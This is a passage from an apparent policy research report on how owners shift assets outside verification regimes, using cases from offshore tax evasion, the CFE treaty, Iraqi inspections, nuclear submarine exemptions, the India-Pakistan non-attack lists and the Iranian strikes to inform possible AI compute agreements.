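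Evaders had good reason to keep their money where it was, because the 2009 treaties required a tax authority to ask about a specific person and already have well-documented grounds for suspicion. The United States made only 894 requests from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 treaties, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned that bank, fewer than one in 20 of those clients would have faced an inquiry.

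Johannesen and Zucman also found no sign that the treaties made the people who stayed more honest. Swiss authorities published the share of interest that European customers of Swiss banks chose to declare at home. This share remained between about 10% and 20%, rising slightly over the period but no faster for countries with a treaty than for those without.

### When reporting became automatic

The next agreement, the Common Reporting Standard, removed the need for suspicion. Banks identify the accounts of foreign residents and report them every year, and tax authorities exchange the reports automatically. More than 100 jurisdictions began sharing information in 2017 and 2018, including all those with a history of strict bank secrecy. The United States has its own system for finding Americans' foreign accounts but does not take part in the standard.

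Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched the roughly 650,000 reports that Denmark receives from foreign banks each year with Danish records of income, wealth and bank transfers. To measure how much hidden money evaders returned to Denmark, they compared transfers from people's own foreign accounts with payments from other people. They estimate that evaders brought home about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden abroad, and began to declare another 20%. A further 10% was still undeclared but had become visible to the tax authority, which could recover the tax through audits, and the remaining 30% was still hidden.

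This is the strongest evidence in any of these fields that owners will stop hiding their assets, but it comes from a country with a well-funded tax authority. Elsewhere, the response has depended on enforcement. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review of the standard's first ten years, cites research that found repatriation rose by up to 73% when havens enforced the rules strictly and did not change when they enforced them weakly. Parrinello also reports that total offshore wealth has not fallen since the standard began. Much of it is in the same places as before, but tax authorities now know about it, so looking only at where the money is would miss most of the agreement's effect.

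Displacement continued alongside this improvement. Bénétrix and colleagues found that household deposits in a haven fell by 28.5% once both the haven and the depositors' home country had committed to automatic exchange. But household deposits in havens without such a commitment rose by 3.1% for each additional haven that made one with the home country. The broader statistics did not show this shift because they combine households with companies and investment funds. Data on declared computing clusters could also hide displacement if they combined owners who had a reason to move with many who did not.

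The United States also attracted money. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, compared it with other non-haven countries and found that foreign deposits in the United States rose by 10.9% once the reporting began. They estimate this increase at $60 billion and the fall in the havens they studied at $46 billion, so the added money cannot all have come from those havens. The figures also do not trace individual deposits from one place to the other.

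Other evaders changed the asset or its legal status. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth*, studied UK property purchases by foreign companies. The reporting standard covers financial assets but not property, and purchases rose among companies from the havens most exposed to the new rules. With the other loopholes Parrinello describes, this makes five ways to avoid a report.

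| Way of avoiding a report | How it works | Evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Change the country | Move deposits to a country outside the standard | Foreign deposits in the United States rose by 10.9% (Casi and colleagues) |
| Change the asset | Sell financial assets and buy property | About $45 billion went into UK property, or 9% of the money that left havens from 2013 to 2016 (Parrinello) |
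| Change the label | Describe a company that only holds investments as an active business, which need not name its owners | Active businesses hold about a quarter of the reported wealth in 16 countries, but the share with false labels is unknown (Parrinello) |
| Change who reports | Hold the account through a fund or trust company that the client may control | At one Isle of Man bank, other firms were responsible for reporting 81% of the relevant wealth (Parrinello) |
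| Change citizenship | Buy a second nationality, so that the bank reports to the wrong country | Haven deposits from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50% after the sales began (Parrinello) |

Some of these routes may soon become harder to use. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to sharing information on crypto-assets and 50 to sharing information on property. The first exchanges are due in 2028, more than a decade after the evaders began buying.

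Not all of the wealth that remains hidden has been displaced. Boas and colleagues looked at Danes who sent money to or from their own foreign accounts and found that in close to 30% of cases the bank had sent Denmark no report. Some of these customers may have found a loophole, but others may have done nothing and had a bank that broke the rules. There are also signs of more elaborate concealment. Bénétrix and colleagues found that after two havens had both joined the system, investment funds and similar institutions in one held more deposits with banks in the other. They interpret this as a sign that evaders were building longer chains of shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can conceal who owns an account.

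### Conditions that favour displacement

Across these fields, displacement was most likely when people could move the asset or activity cheaply, profits were high, gaps in coverage were well known, and professionals were available to organise the move. These conditions were usually all present, as in cocaine trafficking, or all absent, as in fights outside bars, so the studies cannot show how much each contributes.

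A state's strategic assets differ most in how easily they can be moved. A depositor can move money with one instruction, but a uranium enrichment plant or a gigawatt data centre has to stay where it is. According to Parrinello, the designers of the Common Reporting Standard set lighter rules for operating businesses because a company with employees and physical premises is harder to relocate. Model weights are much more like bank deposits than data centres, while chips, which smugglers already trade, fall in between. A government can also leave an existing site in place and build the next one in secret, much as traffickers send the next shipment by a different road.

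Any government that wants forbidden military or AI capabilities probably stands to gain a lot from them, so the reassuring results from hot-spot policing may not apply to it. But governments differ in how much they want these capabilities. Many offenders gave up when police arrived, and some Danes declared their accounts, so it would be a mistake to assume that every owner is determined to cheat.

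People respond to the coverage they are aware of. Johannesen and Zucman found that new treaties reduced deposits by about 13%, while changes in a haven's domestic law that had the same legal effect made no detectable difference. They had expected evaders to respond more to treaties because treaties are easier to notice. A government that helped to negotiate an agreement will know which sites it leaves out, and may have bargained for some of the omissions. Several havens did something similar when they reached their quota of 12 by signing treaties with one another. As a remedy, Johannesen and Zucman proposed a single agreement covering every haven. Although a government may know where the gaps are, it knows less than depositors did about whether they are safe. An evader could learn from the treaties which havens would not share information with France, but no treaty lists what a rival's satellites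 and informants can detect.

Professional organisers make the other conditions easier to exploit. After France and Switzerland strengthened their tax treaty in 2009, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people advised moving $160 million from undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. Johannesen and Zucman also found signs that evaders who hid behind shell companies, which usually requires expert help, responded to treaties much more strongly than others. On their assumptions, a treaty reduced evaders' deposits held through shell companies by around 45%, although the statistics do not show who really owns the deposits.

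States control the police who would normally investigate, and their organisers, including intelligence services and military engineers, are better than any private client's. But a secret that many people share can get out. Somebody recorded the French wealth manager's conversations, newspapers published them, and the money eventually returned to France. Far more people would have to keep quiet about a hidden data centre than about that money.

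A government that wanted to break the rules would therefore usually have a motive to move assets, people to organise the move and a good knowledge of the legal gaps. On this evidence, model weights and new construction are the most likely to end up outside a protected zone, and large existing sites are the least likely. It is harder to predict how often this would happen, because averages across thousands of depositors or hundreds of streets are a poor guide to how a handful of governments would behave. One government's hidden project could also matter more than the compliance of all the others.

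Even when all the conditions hold, owners may stay put if they have little to fear from the rules. The tax evaders of 2009 had mobile assets, large savings at stake, a public list of uncovered havens and expert advisers, yet most of them apparently left their money where it was because the treaties were so unlikely to expose them. If inspections at declared data centres were equally weak, owners could continue forbidden work there without moving anything, and a lack of displacement would be a sign that the agreement was failing.

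## Weapons moved beyond treaty limits, and sites exempted from inspection

Governments have also moved assets outside the area an agreement covers. The largest documented case involves the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed in Paris on 19 November 1990.

### The line at the Ural Mountains

The treaty covered the land from the Atlantic to the Urals. Within it, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. A state with too many had to destroy the excess or convert it to harmless uses. The number it had to destroy or convert depended on what it held in the area when it signed or when the treaty took effect, whichever was greater, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991). A state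 could therefore reduce that number by moving surplus tanks east of the Urals before the signing on 19 November, but not by moving them afterwards.

The delegations exchanged data on their forces the day before the signing. According to an official history of the treaty, available from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet totals were far lower than those Moscow had given in 1988, and alarmed US officials told President George H. W. Bush that the discrepancy was between 20,000 and 40,000 items. Soviet diplomats replied that their army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and had sent another 8,000 to divisions in Asia or depots beyond the Urals. The Senate committee's chapter on the dispute, also on the Federation's site, reports that by Moscow's own count about 57,300 ground weapons had gone east, including 16,400 tanks. Of these tanks, 8,000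 went to military units and 8,400 into storage, so the diplomats' figure may have covered only the first group.

The move also reduced the number of inspections. Each unit or depot that held treaty weapons was an "object of verification", and the number of inspections a state had to accept was a percentage of its objects. The Soviet total fell from about 1,500 objects to fewer than 1,000. At the opening round's 20% quota, the roughly 900 objects that the Senate committee counted meant 180 inspections, instead of the 300 that 1,500 objects would have required.

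### Withdrawal or evasion

The Soviet Union had good reasons to move equipment. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced large unilateral withdrawals in December 1988, and several East European governments had since negotiated the departure of Soviet troops. Moscow also cited a lack of storage west of the Urals and too few facilities to destroy weapons by the treaty's deadlines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* points out that the transfers were legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty.

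The transfers were not secret either. The chief of the Soviet General Staff described many of them at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, and the foreign minister sent Washington detailed figures on 13 October. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported eight days before the signing that tens of thousands of weapons had moved into Asia. Most of the "missing" weapons were where Moscow said they were. In January 1991, US intelligence cut its estimate of the unexplained gap to between 2,000 and 3,000 items, according to the official history's account of the negotiations, available on the Federation of American Scientists site.

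That answers the charge that the Soviets lied about the weapons, but not the charge that they moved them to avoid destroying them. Richard Kerr, the acting CIA director, compared the transfers to the Oklahoma land rush. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee attributed them to a combination of the unilateral cuts, the agreements with East European governments, and the Soviet defence establishment's wish to avoid the destruction rules.

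The timing and destinations support the committee's third explanation. The decision to leave Hungary explains why tanks left the country, but not why they went past the Urals. When the treaty was signed, about 18,500 Soviet ground weapons were still in Eastern Europe, while more than three times as many had already gone beyond the treaty line. According to the committee, most of the units that returned from Eastern Europe after the signing settled within the treaty area. The western Soviet Union evidently had room for some returning forces once moving them farther no longer reduced the number of weapons to be destroyed. But these were units with troops, whereas nearly two-thirds of the weapons sent east went into storage, so the shortage of depots may have been real. Moscow would probably have moved much of the equipment anyway, and the treaty probably affected how much it moved, how far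 and how fast. No published count separates the weapons moved because of the treaty from those that would have moved anyway.

Other signatories also arranged their holdings to suit the rules. Czechoslovakia sharply raised its planned arms exports, which would lower its obligations, and declared that it would export some 5,560 items. NATO planned to pass newer American equipment to allies, who would destroy their older weapons so that the United States might not have to destroy any. The treaty allowed such transfers within an alliance. The Soviet move was exceptional in its scale and because it put the weapons beyond the treaty's limits.

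US officials had told the committee to expect the destruction of some 100,000 Soviet weapons, but the treaty as signed required about 23,000. Even so, much of the displacement was what criminologists call benign. The treaty was meant to prevent a surprise attack on Western Europe, and NATO's commander thought Soviet forces would need months to mobilise and train with the stored equipment. The committee still worried that the weapons could be brought back.

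A smaller dispute, over weapons that had not yet left the treaty area, was never clearly resolved. US negotiators were reasonably confident that about 800 ground weapons there were missing from the Soviet declaration. About 3,000 items reached the east late enough that they might still have been west of the Urals on signature day, and some observers put the undeclared total as high as 18,000. The committee concluded that nobody would ever be able to confirm that figure. A harsher passage in the Senate report, on a separate Federation of American Scientists page, calls the declared data false and treats the declaration as a violation already committed. Even the smaller errors may not have been deliberate, since Kerr's best judgement was that the Soviet figures showed what Moscow intended to have in the area by the time the treaty took effect.

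### Divisions that joined the navy

Other Soviet weapons stayed inside the treaty area but were reassigned on paper. The High Command transferred three motor rifle divisions to naval forces and set up a new coastal defence force. Together, the naval infantry and coastal defence units held 3,738 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns. Moscow argued that these weapons did not count because the treaty did not cover naval forces. It also argued that 1,701 armoured personnel carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces did not count because they were for internal security.

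Relabelling, or displacement by legal category, is cheap compared with moving thousands of tanks by rail. Satellite photographs cannot reveal it because the vehicles stay where they are.

The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet argument. The treaty counted everything it did not list as an exception, and the list did not mention ground weapons in naval units. But the naval label was a natural choice, since the treaty did exempt some naval aircraft. Negotiators had also agreed to exempt naval infantry from routine inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. Inspectors could still request a "challenge" inspection, but the host could refuse by giving a reasonable assurance that no treaty weapons were there. The High Command could therefore see, from how lightly the small naval infantry force was inspected, that it could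 put a larger force under the same label.

The withdrawal from Eastern Europe does not explain this change, because changing who commands a division frees no storage space. The Soviet Union may have wanted stronger coastal defences, but the official history gives no military reason for the change, and Moscow defended it on legal grounds. The evidence of evasion is therefore stronger here than for the transfers across the Urals, though it is still circumstantial.

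### What Moscow had to give back

The United States' main leverage was that it could withhold ratification. On 14 February 1991, after the Soviet Union submitted corrected data that kept the naval exemption, Secretary of State James Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. After four months of negotiation, the Soviet Union made two sets of promises on 14 June.

| Soviet action | Ground weapons | Settlement of June 1991 |
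|---|---|---|
| Moved east of the Urals before signature | About 57,300 | Destroy or convert at least 14,500 there |
| Assigned to naval infantry and coastal defence | 3,738 | Count them, and cut an equal number in addition to the treaty's other reductions |
| Assigned to the Strategic Rocket Forces | 1,701 | Exempt, but Moscow may not increase the number |

The legally binding promise about naval forces included a general rule that all land-based weapons of the limited types would count "irrespective of assignment", unless the documents specifically exempted them. Moscow would therefore have gained nothing under the ceilings from another transfer between services. Neither side had to concede the legal argument. The naval units remained open only to challenge inspections, although Soviet negotiators accepted that systematic refusals would break the agreement.

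Moscow's promise to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals was only politically binding. These 14,500 weapons were about a quarter of what had moved. Moscow also promised not to use the transferred equipment as a strategic reserve or store it in sets ready for military formations. NATO inspectors could watch every weapon being destroyed inside the treaty area. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years* explains that they could check destruction east of the Urals only by satellite, so Moscow promised to leave the wreckage where satellites could see it.

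Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July 1991, and it took effect a year later. Russia, which inherited the pledge, then destroyed little. Six weeks before the deadline at the end of 1995, a Russian general told the other parties that his country could not afford to finish on time. They eventually accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to provide documents and let foreign experts examine the equipment at their own expense. The general also said that weather and lack of maintenance had made the weapons practically useless. He had a reason to play down the delay, but if he was right, the weapons moved beyond the treaty's limits lost most of their value where they were stored.

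The settlement recovered only some of the weapons that had been moved, and the United States secured it by withholding something Moscow wanted. The transfers did not break the treaty, so the other parties could not have reversed them just by enforcing it. An earlier baseline date would have removed much of the incentive to move the weapons. Baker recognised the general problem when senators asked why the treaty covered Soviet forces in the Baltic states, which the United States had never accepted as Soviet territory. He answered that leaving those forces out would have given Moscow an incentive to station as many there as possible.

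### Iraq's sensitive and presidential sites

The Soviet Union put weapons where inspectors had no right to go, whereas Iraq tried to create such places even though UN inspectors had a right of access to every site. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did.

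In June 1996, UNSCOM accepted special rules for sites that Iraq called "sensitive" for reasons of national security. The rules limited each entry team to four inspectors. By December 1997, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, had concluded that the rules did not work. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997), Butler reports that Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, divided sites in Iraq into five kinds at a meeting in Baghdad.

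| Iraq's category | Examples | Access that Iraq would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Factories, military warehouses and camps | Unrestricted |
| National security | Republican Guard and intelligence sites | Under the special rules, and never to the most secret rooms |
| Presidential and sovereign | The president's offices and residences, headquarters of ministries | None, and no flights overhead |
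| Civilian | Private homes | Only with the owner's permission |
| Foreign | Embassies, foreign companies | Inspectors must ask the occupants |

Butler asked for a list or map of the presidential sites so that the Security Council could see how much Iraq wanted to exclude. Aziz refused because a map would help the United States bomb them, but he offered to provide one in return for a written guarantee that this would never happen. Iraq thus made even disclosing the locations of the sites it wanted exempt from inspection conditional on a promise not to attack them.

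UNSCOM suspected that the exemptions helped Iraq hide evidence. At a November briefing (United Nations, 1997), UNSCOM officials described how Iraqis detained inspectors at one location while vehicles rushed to another and removed items. They said that sensitive sites had been involved in the concealment. Even a short delay at the gate, while Iraqi guards argued about the rules, could give their colleagues inside time to burn documents or drive them away. Butler therefore asked for all activity to stop as soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, and Aziz agreed to let the chief inspector enter immediately to make sure activity had stopped. According to Diamond and Leklem in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*, inspectors at the presidential compounds mainly wanted to look for hidden documents and computer data.

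Iraq conceded only after the United States and its allies had assembled more than 30,000 military personnel and 400 combat aircraft in the Gulf region. On 23 February 1998, Aziz and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, signed a memorandum, reproduced in *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). It opened eight named presidential sites to inspectors, but only under special procedures and with senior diplomats present. The usual inspection rules applied everywhere else.

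On the first visits, between 26 March and 2 April, about 71 inspectors briefly visited roughly 1,000 buildings. They found no banned material, but they were surveying the buildings rather than searching them, and Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. The inspectors' report, included in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998), describes largely empty buildings. The sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had cleared the buildings because they expected an air strike. This was plausible with so many aircraft nearby, but a government hiding documents would also have emptied the buildings.

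The report also shows that the boundaries of the exempt areas were hard to settle. Inspectors and Iraqi officials redrew the boundaries of four sites during the visits. UNSCOM wanted 24 hours' notice of any later change, because without it Iraq could extend a site to cover a building that inspectors were about to enter. Iraq would not put this in writing because doing so would imply a continuing right of access, and it maintained that it had agreed to visits only for a limited period.

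### What investigators later found in Iraq

Charles Duelfer led the inspectors on those visits and, after the 2003 invasion, led the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for the weapons. According to Duelfer (2010), Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of banned weapons when American forces occupied Baghdad in April 2003. The exempt sites therefore did not hold a large arsenal by then, though this does not rule out hidden documents in 1997.

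The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's security services had hidden material from inspectors. Before 1996, the Special Republican Guard had specific orders to conceal items related to banned weapons. Its sites later fell into Aziz's national security category, and it guarded the perimeters and main gates of the presidential palaces. Much of this evidence came from detained officials who tended to play down their own role, but captured documents supported their accounts. The Guard's orders were older than the rules for sensitive sites, so the exemption cannot have prompted the original concealment, but it later protected organisations that had already hidden material. Nobody searched the presidential compounds before Iraq emptied them, so whether they ever held banned material remains unproved.

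Some of the secrecy had nothing to do with weapons. Iraq's Special Security Organization ran a laboratory that tested Saddam Hussein's food and clothing for poison. Iraq falsely declared that it belonged to the Ministry of Trade, apparently to protect the president, and inspectors examined it under that label. An inspector who discovered the real owner would have had good reason to be suspicious and would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the laboratory was used for weapons work.

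American analysts made a mistake of this kind on a larger scale. A 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted them for failing to see events as a paranoid dictatorship would. Iraq's leaders also felt vulnerable to Iran and thought uncertainty about their weapons helped protect them, according to the Archive's summary of Saddam's later interviews. This case fits well with Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection can itself endanger a state. Iraq wanted closed sites partly to hide evidence of old programmes, partly to protect its president and partly to conceal weakness, and inspectors could not tell these motives apart from outside the sites.

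### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Iraq claimed its exemptions in defiance of the Security Council, but some exemptions are part of the original agreement. States that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for all their nuclear material in peaceful use, through checks called safeguards. The treaty does not forbid military uses other than weapons, such as fueling submarine reactors, and navies are reluctant to show inspectors how those reactors work. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore allows a state to withdraw material from safeguards while it is used for such a purpose.

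The state has to inform the IAEA, promise not to use the material in weapons, and agree an arrangement with the agency. The exemption lasts only as long as the permitted military use, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful work. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but it has no right to classified information about the reactor. A dishonest government could therefore withdraw more fuel than its submarines need, or divert some of it while inspectors are shut out. The danger is greatest with highly enriched uranium, which American and British submarines use and which is also suitable for bombs. This would be a pure case of sheltering, because the material would enter the exempt category legally and the forbidden work would begin afterwards.

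Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain, announced in 2021, was the clause's first serious test. In March 2023, Australia asked the IAEA to begin negotiating an arrangement. It has said it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and will receive its reactors as complete, welded units. The first submarine is not due until the early 2030s, so in 2026 the exemption covers no Australian submarine fuel, and nobody can yet say how well the checks will work. A welded unit makes diversion difficult, because removing the fuel would require cutting open the reactor and putting the submarine out of service. But the fuel is designed to last for decades, and for most of that time inspectors will have to judge from outside whether it is still there.

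## Nuclear sites: promises not to attack, attacks, and concealment

India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in 2025 and again in 2026. These countries differ too much for a simple comparison, so the most useful evidence is the order of events within each one.

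### India and Pakistan's yearly lists

The agreement grew out of the raid on Iraq, which made Pakistan fear a similar attack. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes intelligence reports Pakistan received in the early 1980s that India might bomb Pakistan's uranium enrichment plants. In 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed the agreement three years later.

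The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), whose text the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) publishes, requires each country to refrain from any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation or facility in the other. These include reactors, enrichment, reprocessing and fuel plants, and any other place that holds nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) announced the latest exchange on 1 January 2026, the 35th since 1992.

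Neither country can check the other's list. Pakistan had long proposed mutual inspections, and its negotiators wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about the agreement. India suspected that the clause would lead to inspections, so Pakistan dropped it. The agreement also sets no limits on either country's weapons programme, so an inspector would have no forbidden work to discover, and a site does not have to meet any condition to be safe from attack.

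Both lists are probably incomplete. Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility "Non-Attack" Agreement*, considers it almost certain that neither country declares the places where it stores nuclear weapons. Some Indian and Pakistani analysts suggest that each country has also left out an enrichment plant. NTI reports that each government has questioned whether the other's list is complete. Outsiders cannot check because all the lists except those of 1999 are secret.

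Even the 1999 lists are vague about locations. Mehmood found that they gave coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds, and estimates that each entry places a site within a circle three to six kilometres in radius, an area of up to about 113 square kilometres. Military planners can keep their targets outside that area, but they could not use the entry to aim at a building. For some sensitive installations, the governments gave the coordinates of a nearby town.

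Mehmood argues that leaving out a site does not break the agreement, because each country may decide which sites to list. This reading is generous, since the text refers to each country's "nuclear installations and facilities" and makes no exceptions. However, neither government has publicly accused the other of violating this part, so both seem content with the arrangement.

Dalton and Mehmood disagree more about whether the promise has any value. Dalton thinks that any stabilising effect disappeared long ago. Mehmood points out that neither India nor Pakistan has attacked the other's nuclear sites, despite a war in 1999 and several later crises. Mehmood also believes that the agreement let both countries spend less on air defences and keep them at lower alert. Military plans are secret, so the claim about air defences is partly inference. The promise did not end Pakistan's fears. Just before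 its nuclear tests in May 1998, Pakistan formally warned India about the consequences of attacking Pakistani nuclear sites.

### Whether the lists displaced anything

The omitted sites would probably have been secret even without the agreement. Both governments were already hiding their weapons work when they signed it. Dalton presumes that few weapons stores existed in 1988, and both countries later dispersed their warheads so that an enemy could not destroy them all at once. Dispersal works only if the enemy does not know where the warheads are, so both militaries had a strong reason to keep the locations secret.

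Owners have little reason to declare a site if they do not believe the promise not to attack it. Dalton expects weapons sites to be targets in an escalating war whether or not they are on the lists. In the owner's choice model, the probability of attack on such a site stays high after it is declared, so the owner gains almost nothing by declaring it.

The wording further weakens the incentive to list sites. The ban covers "any" nuclear installation in the other country, which on a plain reading includes unlisted ones. An owner who leaves out a site therefore keeps its legal protection, although the other side might attack it without knowing what it is. A safe harbour, by contrast, would not protect such a site.

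Pakistani officials complained in 2017 that India was building a secret nuclear facility, apparently a rumoured plant at Challakere in southern India. Dalton explains that India would not have to list the plant until it contained nuclear material. Nothing suggests that India chose the site or kept it secret because of the agreement, so the case does not show displacement. To show that, historians would need to find a site that one of the governments had been willing to run openly until the lists gave it a reason not to, and Dalton and Mehmood describe none.

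### Iraq after the Osirak raid

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had to accept IAEA safeguards on the reactor. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet after a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

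Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work lacked direction, according to Braut-Hegghammer's research as described in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The work might eventually have provided some of the technology for a bomb, but the reactor was poorly designed for that purpose and political support for a weapon was inconsistent. After the raid, Iraq tried to enrich uranium in secret. The size of the programme surprised the UN inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion article in The American Conservative.

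The attack did more than move Iraq's nuclear work from an open site to a hidden one. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq had no organised weapons programme to move, and the attack persuaded its leaders to start one. In the owner's choice model, the value of forbidden work is fixed and only the risk of attack changes, but the raid on Iraq seems to have raised both.

Defenders of the raid argue that the delay was worthwhile because, without it, Saddam Hussein might have had nuclear weapons when he fought the United States and its allies in 1991. The inspections and sanctions that followed the war then kept him from trying again. Defenders therefore consider a covert programme that had produced no bomb by 1991 much better than a reactor that might have supplied one.

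The disagreement depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. The raid removed a serious danger if Saddam would have used the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb without inspectors noticing. If inspectors would have caught him, or if he would have continued without clear direction, the raid replaced a weak, visible programme with a stronger, hidden one. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favours the second possibility, but archives cannot show what Iraq would have decided later. The war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 might also have led Iraq to seek a bomb even without the Israeli raid.

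The defenders' argument also depends on some luck. Inspectors exposed the covert programme because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to accept inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Israel could not have counted on any of this in 1981.

### Iran's concealment before the bombing

An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about Fordow only a few days earlier. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, describe two long investigations of Iran's undeclared work, from 2002 to 2015 and again from 2019. The second concerned four locations where Iran had used or kept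 nuclear material without declaring it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency had clear evidence of these violations by May 2025 but no evidence of a current illicit programme.

Iran therefore hid nuclear sites more than 20 years before anyone bombed them, but fear of bombing could still have been a motive. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in November 2026 that Iran had built underground because the United States and Israel threatened to attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Eslami had an interest in saying so, but the danger was real, and Iran's leaders knew that nuclear sites could become targets because Iranian aircraft had attacked the Iraqi reactor in 1980.

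Fear of attack explains why Fordow was built so deep better than it explains why it was kept secret, because a buried plant can still be declared. Inspectors visited Fordow regularly after 2009, and the mountain protected it just as well as before. But declaring a plant reveals its location to attackers, so an owner who doubts the strength of the rock may want secrecy too. It is therefore hard to tell from the construction alone whether a government is protecting a plant from attack or hiding it from inspectors.

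The rules on notice also allowed some concealment. Under the original version of a provision called Code 3.1, a state normally had to send the IAEA a plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a government could spend years digging and installing equipment before it had to tell anyone. The modified version requires the first design information as soon as the government decides to build. Iran stopped applying the modified version in February 2021, though the IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to do so. As a result, the agency has received no early designs for new reactors that Iran has publicly announced.

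### How inspectors look for undeclared sites

Ordinary safeguards mainly check what a state has declared. Iraq's covert programme showed how much they could miss, and in 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol.

A state that adopts the protocol reports much more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Analysts compare these reports with satellite images, trade records, and information from other governments. If a factory makes more centrifuge parts than the declared plants need, for example, the extra parts may be going to an undeclared plant.

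Inspectors can then ask for "complementary access" to a location, usually with 24 hours' notice. They wipe walls and equipment with cloths and send these to laboratories, which can detect microscopic particles of uranium and measure how enriched they are. A government can remove machines from a building in a few days, but removing every particle is much harder. The International Crisis Group describes one such search in 2020, when Iran agreed to let inspectors into two suspect locations. They took samples at the first and planned to visit the second later that month.

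Iran never ratified the protocol but applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021. Since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran has not updated its declarations under the protocol, and inspectors have had no complementary access. They have also been unable to visit the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so they do not know how many it has. Without that number, they cannot judge whether Iran has enough spare machines for a hidden plant.

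The IAEA thus lost its best means of finding undeclared sites more than four years before the 2025 strikes. It still inspected declared sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. That day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Inspectors have still not seen the plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets, but the IAEA did not know its exact location as of November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

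The strikes badly damaged equipment that Iran could not quickly move. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated the strikes had put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

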